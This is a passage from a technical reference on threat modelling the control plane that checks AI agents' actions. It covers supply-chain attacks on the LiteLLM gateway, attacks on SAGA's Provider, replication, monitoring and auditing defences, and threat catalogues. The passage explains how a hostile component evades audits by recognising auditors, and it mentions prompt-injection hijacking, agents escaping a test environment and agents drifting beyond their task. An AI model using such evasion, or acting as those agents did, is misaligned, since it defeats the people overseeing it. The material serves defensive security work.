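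The 21 October release was available on PyPI for under two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Its malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the application never loaded LiteLLM. The code was also built to extract credentials from the gateway's database. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins.

These are confirmed cases of attackers getting their code into an agent gateway. The published accounts describe stolen credentials, and they do not show anyone making a gateway approve a forbidden action this way. But malicious code inside the server that handles requests could in principle also change how the server answers them.

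### Protecting the gateway's secrets and updates

For the purchasing company, theft may be worse than a wrong decision. Keeping the bank password in the control plane stops the agent from bypassing the checks, but it also makes the control plane the best place to steal the password. The company can reduce the damage by having the bank accept logins only from the company's network and by using credentials that work for only one payment.

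LiteLLM describes running two gateways, one for models and one for tools, so that a break-in at the tool gateway does not expose the model keys. This helps against an attacker who breaks into one gateway, but not if a company installs the same malicious update on both.

A company can avoid many malicious updates by pinning the exact version and hash of each package it installs. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected in March because it pinned its dependencies this way. PyPI also recommends waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing anything new. Both malicious releases disappeared within three hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. Waiting works only if other people install the release first and notice something wrong. It also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a scan for known vulnerabilities.

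Signed releases give only partial protection. After the March attack, in which the attacker uploaded packages directly, Dholakia and Jaff planned signatures that would let customers verify a release even if someone had stolen the publishing passwords. Those signatures would expose a repeat of that attack. But in October the attacker used LiteLLM's own release pipeline, and a pipeline's signature shows only that a release passed through it. The build records for October's container image did contain a warning sign, since the source repository they listed differed from the real one by a hyphen in its name.

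### SAGA's Provider and its parts

Laws and colleagues attacked SAGA, a research architecture that controls which agents may contact one another, to study what a hostile component can do. SAGA's central service is called the Provider. Suppose a supplier's sales agent wants to contact the purchasing agent.

1. The purchasing agent's owner has already registered it with the Provider, along with a contact policy and a stock of one-time keys.
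2. The sales agent asks the Provider for permission to make contact.
3. The Provider checks the policy and how many contacts the sales agent has left. If the answer is yes, it returns the purchasing agent's contact details and a single one-time key.
4. The two agents use that key to create an access token, which has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. Until it runs out, they communicate without the Provider.

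The Provider has three parts. The protocol manager handles requests and replies, the access-control engine decides whether policy permits a contact, and the database stores users, agents, policies and keys. SAGA decides about contacts rather than tool calls, but these parts correspond fairly closely to an enforcement point, a policy engine and the records both rely on.

SAGA's original design assumed an honest Provider. Laws and colleagues assumed instead that an attacker controls a minority of the copies of each part, possibly including the lead copy. They carried out 16 attacks in six categories.

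| Attack category | Example | Property violated | Parts that can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep users out | Change a new user's password before storing it | Availability | Protocol manager, database |
| Hide who owns an agent | Skip the check of a user's real identity | Integrity | Protocol manager |
| Extract private data | Copy email addresses and passwords | Confidentiality | Protocol manager, database |
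| Stop owners from managing agents | Discard a revocation and report success | Availability and integrity | Protocol manager, database |
| Allow forbidden contact | Answer "permitted" whatever the policy states | Integrity | All three |
| Block permitted contact | Delete an agent's one-time keys | Availability | All three |

Of the 16 attacks, two came from the access-control engine, seven from the protocol manager and seven from the database. These numbers partly reflect which attacks the researchers chose to try, but a company that protected only the access-control engine, which makes the decisions, would leave the other 14 attacks possible.

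Some of the damage remains after the company replaces the hostile component. In one attack, the protocol manager gives a malicious agent all of its target's one-time keys instead of one, so the agent can start new sessions later without asking the Provider again. Stolen passwords also remain useful to the thief. Even the attack that keeps a user out can have a lasting effect, because SAGA allows each person only one identity and the corrupted registration may occupy it.

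### Replicas that have to agree

The strongest defence that Laws and colleagues describe is Byzantine replication. The system runs several copies of a component and acts only on a result that enough of them agree on. It needs 3*f* + 1 copies to tolerate *f* hostile ones.

If up to *f* of *n* replicas are hostile, they may all stay silent, so the system can wait for only *n* − *f* replicas to agree. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* replicas. If all the shared replicas were hostile, they could support "allow" in one group and "deny" in the other. At least one must therefore be honest, which requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. With four replicas, one of them hostile, any two groups of three share at least two replicas, so at least one shared replica is honest. With three replicas and groups of two, the only shared replica might be the hostile one.

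SAGA's ordinary replication needs only 2*f* + 1 replicas to survive *f* failures, because it assumes that a failed replica stops working and never gives false answers.

The guarantee holds only while no more than *f* replicas are hostile. If the purchasing company runs four copies of the same gateway software and updates them all overnight, one malicious release makes all four hostile. One administrator with access to all four could do the same. To prevent this, the company would have to stagger its updates and divide the administrators' access between the replicas. Running different software on each replica would help more, but it would be expensive to build and maintain.

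Even when the assumption holds, replication does not prevent data theft. The replicas have to agree on what the system does, but a hostile replica can copy the data it stores without changing any answer, so the honest ones see no disagreement. Adding a fourth replica also gives an attacker another place to steal from. The company can limit the loss by storing less data on the replicas. For example, it could keep the key that signs payments in a separate hardware device that signs each approved transfer without revealing the key.

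### Monitoring and auditing

Laws and colleagues also propose two cheaper defences, which detect a hostile Provider instead of preventing it from acting.

In the first, the cloud operator runs a monitor. It records each request and reply before the Provider's code can alter them, and reads the database separately. It checks that every successful request matches exactly one change in the database, that every change has a corresponding request, and that each reply follows from the stored policy. If the Provider reports that it has revoked an agent but the database has not changed, the monitor raises an alarm after a short wait, set to 100 milliseconds in the tests to allow for ordinary network delay.

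In the test, the hostile part was the controller, which combines the protocol manager and the access-control engine, and the monitor detected every injected attack. However, the researchers obtained the database's contents by querying it, and a hostile database could return false results. They suggest reading the files on disk instead. The monitor must also be trustworthy, and because it sees decrypted traffic, it is another target for data theft.

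In the second defence, users run the audits themselves. An auditor performs actions whose correct result is known. It tries to register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider should refuse. It registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it. It also sets up one pair of agents whose policies forbid contact and another pair whose policies permit it. A single wrong result shows that some part of the Provider is faulty or hostile, although the auditor may not be able to tell which one.

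The choice between monitoring and auditing depends partly on whom the company distrusts. Monitoring helps little if an insider at the cloud operator controls the monitor. Auditing needs no special access, so a customer can do it without the operator's cooperation.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | Throughput compared with SAGA, for the most common requests |
|---|---|
| Byzantine replication | About 1% |
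| Monitoring | About 95% |
| Client-side auditing | About 85% |

All the replicas ran in containers on one 16-core machine, so the results are useful for comparing the designs but not for predicting performance in a real deployment. Each system could tolerate one faulty database replica, which required three replicas for SAGA and four for the Byzantine version. The benchmarks replicated only the database, which Laws and colleagues say accounts for most of the overhead. Replicating the controller as well would presumably slow the Byzantine version further. In the auditing test, audits made up 25% of all requests, so a company that audited less would lose less throughput but wait longer for a detection.

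Whether a service can tolerate a drop to 1% depends on how busy it is. The purchasing company's 100,000 daily actions average 69 a minute. If the ordinary system could handle 10,000 requests a minute, the Byzantine version would handle about 100. That would be enough for the average load, but perhaps not for the morning when every invoice arrives.

Delay is less of a problem than throughput. For agents in Europe and Asia with a Provider in the United States, Byzantine replication raised the delay before contact from about 0.3 to 2.5 seconds, while the language models' computation took between 8 and 34 seconds in the same tasks. But SAGA's agents contact the Provider only when they need a new token. A control plane that checked every tool call would add the delay to each call.

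The hybrid design divides users and agents among several Providers. Those handling the most sensitive agents use Byzantine replication and the rest use monitoring. A hostile component in one Provider affects only that Provider's share of the data. With one of ten Providers using Byzantine replication, the average delay was about 0.6 seconds, roughly twice SAGA's, but sensitive agents still wait the full 2.5 seconds. All requests pass through a router, which must also be trustworthy because a hostile one might send a sensitive agent's request to a less protected Provider.

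This division would suit the purchasing company, which could use Byzantine replication for payments and changes of bank details, and monitoring for the far more common requests to read invoices.

### How long an audit takes to find an attack

Let α be the probability that the Provider misbehaves on any one check, *q* the probability that the check detects it, *m* the number of checks in each audit cycle, and δ the time between cycles.

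1. A single check finds an attack with probability α*q*.
2. If the checks are independent, all *m* of them find nothing with probability (1 − α*q*)ᵐ.
3. A cycle therefore finds an attack with probability *s* = 1 − (1 − α*q*)ᵐ.
4. The average number of cycles until the first detection is 1/*s*, and each lasts δ.

The expected time to detection is

*E* = δ / (1 − (1 − α*q*)ᵐ).

With four checks every 15 seconds and perfect detection (*m* = 4, δ = 15, *q* = 1), the formula gives the following.

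| Checks that meet an attack (α) | Average time to detection | Time for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 seconds | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| 1% | 381 seconds | Almost 29 minutes |

A hostile component that misbehaves less often survives longer, but it does not get many more wrong decisions through. The purchasing company's agents attempt about 1.16 actions a second. If the engine decides 10% of them wrongly, it lasts 44 seconds and makes about five wrong decisions. If it decides 1% wrongly, it lasts 381 seconds and makes about four. Auditing therefore works well against an attack that needs hundreds of wrong decisions, such as copying a customer database record by record, but badly against a theft that needs only one large transfer.

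### When the checks are not independent

The formula assumes that the checks are independent and equally likely to meet an attack. Suppose instead that a hostile Provider has a 10% chance in each cycle of cheating on all four checks and otherwise cheats on none. The chance of detecting it in a given cycle then falls from 34% to 10%, and the average wait rises from 44 seconds to 150. The average wait is also 150 seconds if the Provider only discards revocations and does so 10% of the time, because only one of the four checks can detect that.

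A targeted attack is worse. The dishonest administrator's engine misbehaves only for payments to her account. If no audit involves that account, α is zero for every check, and the audits will never detect the misbehavior, however often they run.

In Laws and colleagues' test, a hostile controller altered each request with probability 30%, regardless of who had sent it. Auditing found errors at about the predicted rate of 3.6 a minute. But the researchers generated the attacks using the same random rule that the formula assumes, so the test confirms the arithmetic without showing whether a real attacker would behave that way.

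### When the auditor looks different

The formula also assumes that the Provider cannot distinguish an auditor from an ordinary user. If it can recognise 90% of the audits and behaves correctly during them, the auditor sees an attack rate of 1% instead of 10%, and the average wait rises from 44 seconds to 381. If it recognises all of them, the auditor finds nothing.

Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors use the same software and the same kinds of account and network connection as everyone else, and vary their timing. The audit makes this difficult. Few real users register an agent, revoke it and try to contact it within seconds, and fewer do so every 15 seconds. Honest users also rarely register with invalid credentials. SAGA ties each account to a verified person, so auditors cannot keep creating new accounts to avoid recognition.

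The purchasing company could make its audits harder to recognise by using real work, such as submitting a genuine $14,000 invoice for payment without the finance manager's approval. If the engine allows the payment, something is wrong. The company should arrange beforehand for the bank to refuse the transfer, because an instruction inside the control plane to block it would reveal the test to a hostile component.

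### Repeating the engine's decisions

Tallam gives another reason to think a company could detect a hostile decision component. In the five-plane architecture, the reasoning plane is deterministic, so the same policy, authority and session state always produce the same decision. An auditor can therefore rerun the policy on the stored record of a decision and compare the results. If the record contains an unapproved $14,000 payment, a $10,000 limit and the decision "allow", rerunning the policy returns a different decision and exposes the problem.

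This covers every recorded decision rather than a sample, and it would catch the administrator's favoured account. Tallam adds the condition that protection of the audit records must not depend on the reasoning plane, since the hostile component could otherwise rewrite them.

That condition is necessary but not sufficient. A hostile engine can put false inputs in the record when it is first written. If the engine records the payment as $9,000, the second evaluation also returns "allow", even though nobody has altered the record since. The enforcement point should therefore record the request before the engine receives it. SAGA's monitor similarly captures requests before they reach the Provider, and can be seen as a version of Tallam's idea that gets its inputs from an independent source.

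The auditor also needs a clean copy of the engine. If an altered release introduced the fault, rerunning that release will reproduce the wrong answer. An older version may work if it can handle any later changes to the rules. Decisions that include a language model's judgement are harder to repeat, but the auditor can still check whether the engine correctly applied the fixed rules to the judgement it recorded.

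Tallam's published tests did not include a hostile reasoning plane, so the case for re-evaluation rests on argument rather than test results. Even if re-evaluation works, it detects a wrong decision only after the engine has made it. For large payments, the company could run a second engine before releasing the money and hold the transfer if the two disagree. The second engine should have a different administrator and update schedule. With only two engines, the company cannot tell which one is wrong when they disagree. Either engine can block payments, but neither can release a large one alone.

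### Replacing a hostile component

Laws and colleagues propose rebuilding a hostile component from a trusted image while users pause their agents. The image has to predate the attack, which may have started long before anybody noticed it. In LiteLLM's case, the key became public on 27 May and the attacker first used it on 10 October, 11 days before the malicious release. A company in that position should review everything an attacker could have changed with the key since May, not just since October.

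Installing a clean version does not recover what the old one leaked. After both LiteLLM attacks, affected users were advised to replace every credential on the machine. The purchasing company would likewise have to replace the bank login, the database passwords and the keys that sign policies and audit records. It should create the new credentials on a different machine, so that a hostile component it has missed cannot copy them too. It should then repeat the decisions made during the exposed period and compare the approved payments with the bank statement.

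## Which threat categories should the threat model list?

A threat model needs a list of categories so that the people writing it consider more than the attacks they have already read about. Several organisations have published lists for AI agents, but most of these lists concentrate on attacks against the agent itself, so a company that copies one may leave out attacks on the control plane.

### STRIDE

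A common starting point is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up in 1999 for software in general. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. Each can affect the purchasing agent and, separately, the control plane that checks it.

| Category | Meaning | Against the purchasing agent | Against its control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger emails the agent as the paper supplier | A stranger answers an approval request as the finance manager |
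| Tampering | Changing data or software without authority | Someone alters an invoice before the agent reads it | Someone raises the limit in the policy file |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | The clerk denies having asked for a payment | The manager denies an approval, and the audit record doesn't show who gave it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone who should not have it | The agent emails the supplier list to a stranger | Someone copies the bank password |
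| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | An enormous file keeps the agent busy all morning | A flood of requests stops the policy engine from answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | A clerk gets the agent to make a payment she may not make herself | An agent gains the right to edit the policy |

A defender usually takes the system one part at a time and asks which of the six threat categories could apply to it. AARM has seven components, which gives 42 questions, many of them with quick answers.

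Microsoft and AEGIS both include a STRIDE table in their threat models, but the tables list different threats. Under denial of service, Microsoft lists runaway agents, expensive loops and failures that spread from one agent to another, while AEGIS lists a flood of requests to the decision endpoint. A company that copied only Microsoft's table would prepare for agents that use too many resources, but might not consider an attacker who overloads the policy engine.

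STRIDE fits some attacks badly. When the purchasing agent pays a $12,000 invoice in three parts of $4,000, nobody has impersonated anyone, altered anything or gained a permission. The attack could count as elevation of privilege only in the loose sense that the agent pays out more than the limit allows. AEGIS describes this kind of attack as a separate scenario and gives no example of it in its STRIDE table. It is also hard to classify a case where the finance manager approves a bad payment because the agent's summary left something out.

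STRIDE seems to cover two of the four threats that *MAESTRO Threat Modeling*, a page from IriusRisk, a vendor of threat-modelling software, criticises it for missing. Data poisoning is a form of tampering, and model extraction is information disclosure. The other two, misaligned agents and collusion between agents, are harder to fit into STRIDE because each agent might use only permissions it has been given.

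### Threats to the agent and threats to its control plane

One way to separate threats to the agent from threats to the control plane is to ask whether the attack would still be possible without the control plane. Prompt injection is a threat to the agent because text hidden in an invoice could still steer it. Flooding the policy engine with requests is a threat to the control plane because the attack would have no target.

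Errico divides an attack on an agent into four stages:

1. Injection: the attacker places malicious instructions in something the agent will read.
2. Hijacking: the agent takes them for legitimate instructions and changes its plan.
3. Execution: the agent calls tools with parameters the attacker has chosen.
4. Impact: the calls take effect in other systems.

AARM intervenes between the hijacking and execution stages, when the agent has chosen an action but has not run it. An attack on the agent therefore reaches the control plane as an ordinary request to be allowed or refused. An attack on the control plane itself may skip injection and hijacking, as when an administrator edits the payment limit.

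Hijacked agents and attacks on the control plane need different countermeasures. The control plane is the defence against a hijacked agent, but if the control plane itself is attacked, the company needs a defence that works without it, such as the bank's own daily cap.

Some attacks belong on the list as threats to both the agent and the control plane. In one of Errico's examples, an attacker plants a false user preference in an agent's long-term memory so that the agent copies an outside address on every email that contains financial data. This threatens the agent, but if the control plane also used this memory to judge what the user wanted, the planted preference would make the forbidden email look legitimate.

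A list built around attackers will also miss what Errico calls intent drift. For example, a user asks an agent to help prepare for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client, searches the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, searches for data on the competitor, and ends up reading confidential strategy documents. Each step seems reasonable given the one before, and no one has injected anything. The control plane is again the defence, since it can compare each action with the original request.

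### What the published catalogues cover

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the best-known list. OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The ten entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that these risks are not theoretical, but their announcement names an incident or exploit for only six of them, and none for the entries on identity, communication between agents, cascading failures and human trust.

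*ATLAS* (2026), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a much longer catalogue. The current version, 2026.07, groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, which are the purposes the techniques serve, such as gaining access or stealing credentials. Version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics and 66 techniques in October 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). MITRE has since added lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one system to others.

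Several ATLAS techniques concern control planes, although MITRE does not group them that way. A stolen browser session can give an attacker an administrator's access to an agent's control panel. A flaw in security software can let an attacker disable it. An attacker can inject an instruction that the agent carries out only after a later message, which defeats a control that blocks certain tools only while untrusted text is in the conversation. An attacker can also launch their own agent inside the company with its user prompts switched off, so that it runs uninterrupted.

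MAESTRO sorts threats by the layer where they arise. Huang (2025) introduced it through the Cloud Security Alliance in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, with seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. According to the Alliance, version 2.0 has ten layers, some of which cut across the others and enforce a "Trust Control Plane" covering governance, safety, monitoring and identity.

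These documents use the term "control plane" differently, which can make them confusing to compare. A Cloud Security Alliance draft describes an "Agentic Control Plane" in which AARM supplies only the runtime enforcement. Microsoft's threat model uses "platform control plane" for package registries, release pipelines, audit systems and deployment targets, which are mostly outside the runtime control plane as defined here.

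AARM's list of threats may still change. Version 1.0 came out in February 2026, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* invites its members to help shape the threat model and conformance requirements.

| Catalogue | What it includes | What it omits or assumes away |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | Altered policies and logs, impersonated agents, replayed messages, unsafe approvals, supply chain tampering, missing configuration | Has no entry for permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one |
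| AEGIS ATM-1 | Bypass, policy tampering, false identity, altered logs, coordinated low-risk actions, prompt injection | None of the six main scenarios covers misled approvers or a blocked stop order. Accepts some risk from insiders with valid logins and unknown flaws in trusted components |
| Tallam's five-plane paper | Prompt injection, tool chains, overreaching connectors, evaded approvals, delegation, poor audit evidence, altered workflows | Excludes denial of service and side channels, and assumes an honest reasoning plane |
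| Errico's AARM | Eleven threats, nearly all to the agent, such as injection, intent drift and poisoned memory | Excludes denial of service and deceived approvers. Trusts the control plane, its policies and its keys |
| OWASP's agentic list | Ten threats, mostly to the agent, including misled operators and suppliers | No title mentions the policy, the audit record, the stop mechanism or an unavailable check |
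| MITRE's ATLAS | Attackers' techniques, including changed agent settings and flaws in security software | Starts from an adversary, so intent drift fits poorly |
| MAESTRO | The layers in which threats arise | Sorts by layer, so one attack on a control plane may appear in several places |

AEGIS comes closest to a threat model of the control plane itself. All of its six scenarios except prompt injection would make no sense without a control plane, or would at least need a different target.

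Two of Tallam's threats are easy to overlook. Connector overreach means an agent reads far more than its task needs, such as a whole mailbox when the task concerns one conversation. Workflow integrity loss means permitted changes turn an approved business process into a different one. For example, the purchasing agent, which is allowed to update delivery records, might start marking goods as received so that invoices clear faster. Every update is permitted, but the company no longer checks deliveries before it pays.

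### A combined list

The eleven categories below are this reference's own synthesis of the catalogues above and the attacks described in earlier sections. No standards body has adopted them.

| Category | Asset | Attacker's goal | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable checks | The policy engine's ability to answer | Get actions through unchecked, or halt work | The attacker can overload or crash the engine |
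| Blocked stopping or revocation | The operators' power to halt an agent | Keep a compromised agent working | The attacker can cut off or ignore the stop order |
| Unmediated paths | Complete mediation | Reach the target without a check | Some login, tool or network route avoids the enforcement point |
| Forbidden combinations of permitted actions | Limits on totals and on the flow of data | Achieve in parts what the rules forbid as a whole | The rules judge each action or agent separately |
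| Excess delegated authority | Permissions | Borrow someone else's permissions | An agent has more authority than its task needs |
| Altered policy or configuration | Rules and settings | Make a forbidden action permissible | The attacker can edit the rules or bring back old ones |
| False identity or evidence | The facts behind each decision | Obtain a wrong "allow" | The engine accepts weak proof, or records that others can edit |
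| Misled approvers | The approver's judgement | Get a person to approve a forbidden action | The approver lacks facts, time or a second source |
| Missing or altered records | Audit records | Hide an action or blame someone else | The attacker can change the only copy, or the action never reaches the recorder |
| Compromised components or suppliers | The trusted computing base | Control decisions or steal secrets | The attacker has an administrator's login or can alter an update |
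| Use against legitimate users | People's access to their own work | Block payments or lock people out | The control plane reacts automatically to signals an attacker can forge or provoke |

The next table rates the evidence for each threat using MITRE's three-level maturity scale. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system. "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The table adds a lower level, "argued", for threats that rest on reasoning alone. The ratings are not MITRE's, and they describe how good the evidence is, not how likely or serious an attack would be.

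| Category | Consequence | Main countermeasure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable checks | Unchecked payments in a fail-open system, no payments in a fail-closed one | Fail closed, with limits on each agent's requests | Argued |
| Blocked stopping or revocation | Harm continues after staff have noticed it | Short-lived credentials, revoked outside the agent's reach | Feasible: researchers made a hostile service discard revocations |
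| Unmediated paths | The control plane neither blocks nor records the action | Make the target accept only requests from the enforcement point | Demonstrated: OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment |
| Forbidden combinations of permitted actions | Totals exceed a limit, or data leaks in pieces | Running totals and labels shared by all agents | Feasible: a constructed test with fragments of a record |
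| Excess delegated authority | An agent does for one person what only another may order | Limit each agent to permissions shared along its delegation chain | Demonstrated: laboratory agents obeyed people who did not own them |
| Altered policy or configuration | Every later decision may be wrong | Signed policies, a minimum version and a second person's approval | Demonstrated: researchers showed an attack on OpenClaw's settings |
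| False identity or evidence | The engine applies the right rule to false facts | Get facts from a source the requester cannot edit | Demonstrated: a researcher impersonated an agent's owner |
| Misled approvers | A person authorises the harm | A display generated from the action, and fewer requests | Demonstrated: most testers approved a planted dangerous command |
| Missing or altered records | Nobody can tell what happened | An independent copy, compared with the bank statement | Demonstrated: Microsoft's Copilot left file access out of its log |
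| Compromised components or suppliers | Any of the other consequences | Pinned versions and independent checks on decisions | Realized: the two attacks on LiteLLM |
| Use against legitimate users | Honest work stops | Review before automatic refusals, and a way to appeal | Feasible: a hostile service blocked permitted contacts in a test |

Some ratings are debatable. One could rate unmediated paths as "realized" because the July attack on Hugging Face was a real incident, although the agents defeated the isolation around a test, not a company's policy engine. The laboratory agents that obeyed strangers and accepted a false owner also had no separate control plane, and a well-built identity check might have stopped both laboratory attacks.

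The list deliberately leaves out prompt injection, poisoned memory and intent drift, which are threats to the agent. A company still needs to defend the agent, so it should use OWASP's list alongside this one.

Information disclosure also has no separate category, although it is one of STRIDE's six. Theft of the control plane's passwords falls under compromised components. Learning the rules is harder to categorize, because it does no damage until someone uses the knowledge. AEGIS describes an attacker who infers which rules exist from how long the engine takes to answer, and another who varies a request slightly and watches how the risk score changes. The company can show scores only to staff and hide them from agents. It should still tell the agent briefly why it refused a payment, since an agent that gets no reason may keep trying. A company with valuable secret rules, such as a bank's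 fraud thresholds, could reasonably add information disclosure as a twelfth category.

### Why one incident may need several labels

Some categories describe how the attacker got in, such as through a compromised supplier, while others describe what failed, such as the audit record, or who was harmed. One incident can therefore correctly belong to several categories.

October's attack on LiteLLM needs at least three labels. For customers, it was a compromised supplier. Inside LiteLLM, the stolen tokens count as false identity and the deleted workflow records as missing records. A fourth label, altered configuration, is debatable because LiteLLM, not the attacker, had relaxed the release check. If the company recorded only "compromised supplier", it would probably consider pinning package versions but overlook protecting its own approvers' logins.

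Even a single step can need two labels. If the purchasing agent still has an old password for the bank's website, the password is excess authority and the website is an unmediated path. Changing the password removes the excess authority, but the website would still be an unmediated path if someone later gave the agent a new password.

MITRE makes similar distinctions in ATLAS. Suppose an agent reads false data through one of its tools. If the attacker planted the data in a source the company trusts, MITRE calls this data poisoning, and it may also count as prompt infiltration if the attacker used a public form or mailbox. If the agent fetched the content from the attacker's own website, it may be a drive-by compromise instead. If the tool itself altered the result, it is tool poisoning. The company would have to fix something different in each case, even if the agent read the same words.

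A workable rule is to add a label for every control that could have stopped the attack. For statistics, the company can use the earliest of these controls to fail as the main label, so that it counts each incident once.

### Two entries for the purchasing agent

The entries below use the same fields as the combined list, plus a few more. The first concerns a supplier's bank details. The second adapts what AEGIS calls federation signal poisoning, in which organisations share security warnings and an attacker sends false ones.

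| Field | False bank details | Forged fraud warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Main category | False identity or evidence | Use against legitimate users |
| Other labels | Misled approvers, if a caller persuaded someone to make the change | False identity or evidence |
| Asset | The supplier records that the engine compares with invoices | The paper supplier's access to payment |
| Attacker | A stranger posing as the supplier, or an employee who can edit records | A rival or extortionist who can send warnings to a shared service |
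| Goal | Receive the supplier's payments | Stop the supplier from being paid |
| Precondition | One employee can change an account, and nobody confirms it with the supplier | The engine refuses payments automatically after an unverified warning |
| Consequence | With five invoices of $3,000 a month, a loss of $15,000 in the first month | Unpaid invoices, and possibly no more paper |
| Main countermeasure | Phone the supplier on a known number, and require a second employee's approval | Verify the sender, and treat a warning as a reason for review |
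| Likely first sign | The supplier asks why it has not been paid | Refusals suddenly rise for one supplier |
| Evidence | Demonstrated for false identity in general, argued for supplier records | Argued |
| Remaining risk | Two employees may collude, or a caller may deceive both | The finance manager has more payments to review |
| Responsible | Finance manager | Security team |

Two of the company's existing defences do not help against the attack in the first entry. Each invoice is under $10,000, so the approval rule never applies. Daily reconciliation finds no mismatch, because the audit record and the bank statement show the same account number. The company therefore depends on the supplier to complain, which may take a month or more. A temporary hold on the first payment to any changed account would give the company a better chance of catching the attack.

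In the second entry, AEGIS lists three ways to create the false warnings: forging them, resending old ones that were genuine when signed, and setting up many fake participants to outvote the honest ones. A signature check stops simple forgeries, but stopping the other two requires expiry dates on warnings and a limit on who may join. Sending flagged payments to review is also risky when the warning is true, since a tired manager might approve a payment that an automatic refusal would have stopped.

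### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, and NIST sets no deadline for private companies. US federal agencies must choose security controls for their systems from a separate catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, which other organisations may also use. The catalogue's control AC-25 is a reference monitor, and it repeats Anderson's three requirements almost word for word. It is not in NIST's standard sets of controls, so an agency has to add it. Control AU-5 requires an alert when audit logging fails, which addresses one cause of missing records. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for several agents working together. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that a NIST researcher sat on the board that reviewed OWASP's list, but the list is not NIST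 guidance.

The EU AI Act is binding, but Articles 12, 14 and 15 apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers' invoices is not one of the listed uses, so all three articles probably would not apply to the purchasing agent.

| Article | What it requires of a high-risk system | Related categories | What it leaves open |
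|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic recording of events throughout the system's lifetime | Missing or altered records | Does not demand hash chains, signatures or an independent copy |
| 14 | Effective human oversight, including awareness of over-reliance and the means to override the system or stop it safely | Blocked stopping, misled approvers | Sets no limit on an overseer's workload, and requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification |
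| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience to faults and to unauthorised attempts to alter the system's use or outputs | Unavailable checks, altered policy, false evidence, compromised components | Mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but does not require a system to fail closed |

A company's log could satisfy Article 12's wording on automatic recording even if an administrator can rewrite it, although Article 15's cybersecurity duty might then apply. The articles set goals and leave most of the engineering to the provider.

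These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

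## How are the threats ranked and the defences tested?

A company cannot deal with eleven categories of threat at once, so it has to decide where to start. AEGIS ranks threats by how likely an attack is, how severe its impact would be, how easily the company would detect it, and how difficult it is to mitigate. It rates bypass and policy tampering as critical, and identity spoofing and coordinated abuse by several agents as high.

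### From four factors to an order of work

AEGIS uses a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and impact to rate the risks that remain after its controls are applied. The rating determines who may accept a risk. A security lead can accept a low risk, but only the board of directors can accept a critical one.

The likelihood and impact levels below are invented to show how this might work for the purchasing company.

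| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Matrix rating | Detection | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets a supplier's bank details changed | Medium | Moderate | Medium | Slow, because the supplier may take a month to complain | Easy |
| Somebody pays from the bank's website with the agent's old password | Low | Major | Medium | Fast, through daily reconciliation | Easy |
| A software update contains malicious code | Low | Catastrophic | High | Slow | Hard |

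The first two threats tie in the matrix, but the first deserves more attention because it could continue unnoticed for a month. AEGIS gives no formula for including detectability and difficulty, and difficulty can raise or lower a threat's priority. A threat that is hard to mitigate will remain dangerous for longer, but the company may still change the old password first because that takes five minutes.

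Some assessments multiply likelihood by impact instead. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, a risk rated 3 on both scores 9. On a five-point scale, this method gives a constant nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5). AEGIS's matrix rates the nuisance low and the catastrophe medium, which seems more sensible.

### Why likelihood is the weakest factor

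The healthcare study gives prompt injection a likelihood of 4, partly because it is "always feasible". That describes how easy the attack is, but not how often anyone will try it. There are few incidents to count, so experts have to guess how often attacks will happen.

Suppose the purchasing company has gone two years without a fraudulent payment. If successful frauds occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of none in two years is e^(−2λ). This is still 5% when λ = 1.5, so two years without a fraud do not rule out an average of three every two years.

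The rate will probably also change as attackers adapt. If the company protects one route, they may try another, and a newly published technique can quickly make a rare attack common. Benchmarks do not solve this problem. *AgentTrap* (2026) tests how agents respond to malicious third-party add-ons, but it aims to cover many kinds of harm, not to estimate how often a company will encounter each one.

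The company can estimate each threat's likelihood as a range and check whether the ranking changes across that range. If the ranking changes, impact and the access an attacker needs are a better basis for it than a precise-looking guess at likelihood.

### An attack tree for one fraudulent payment

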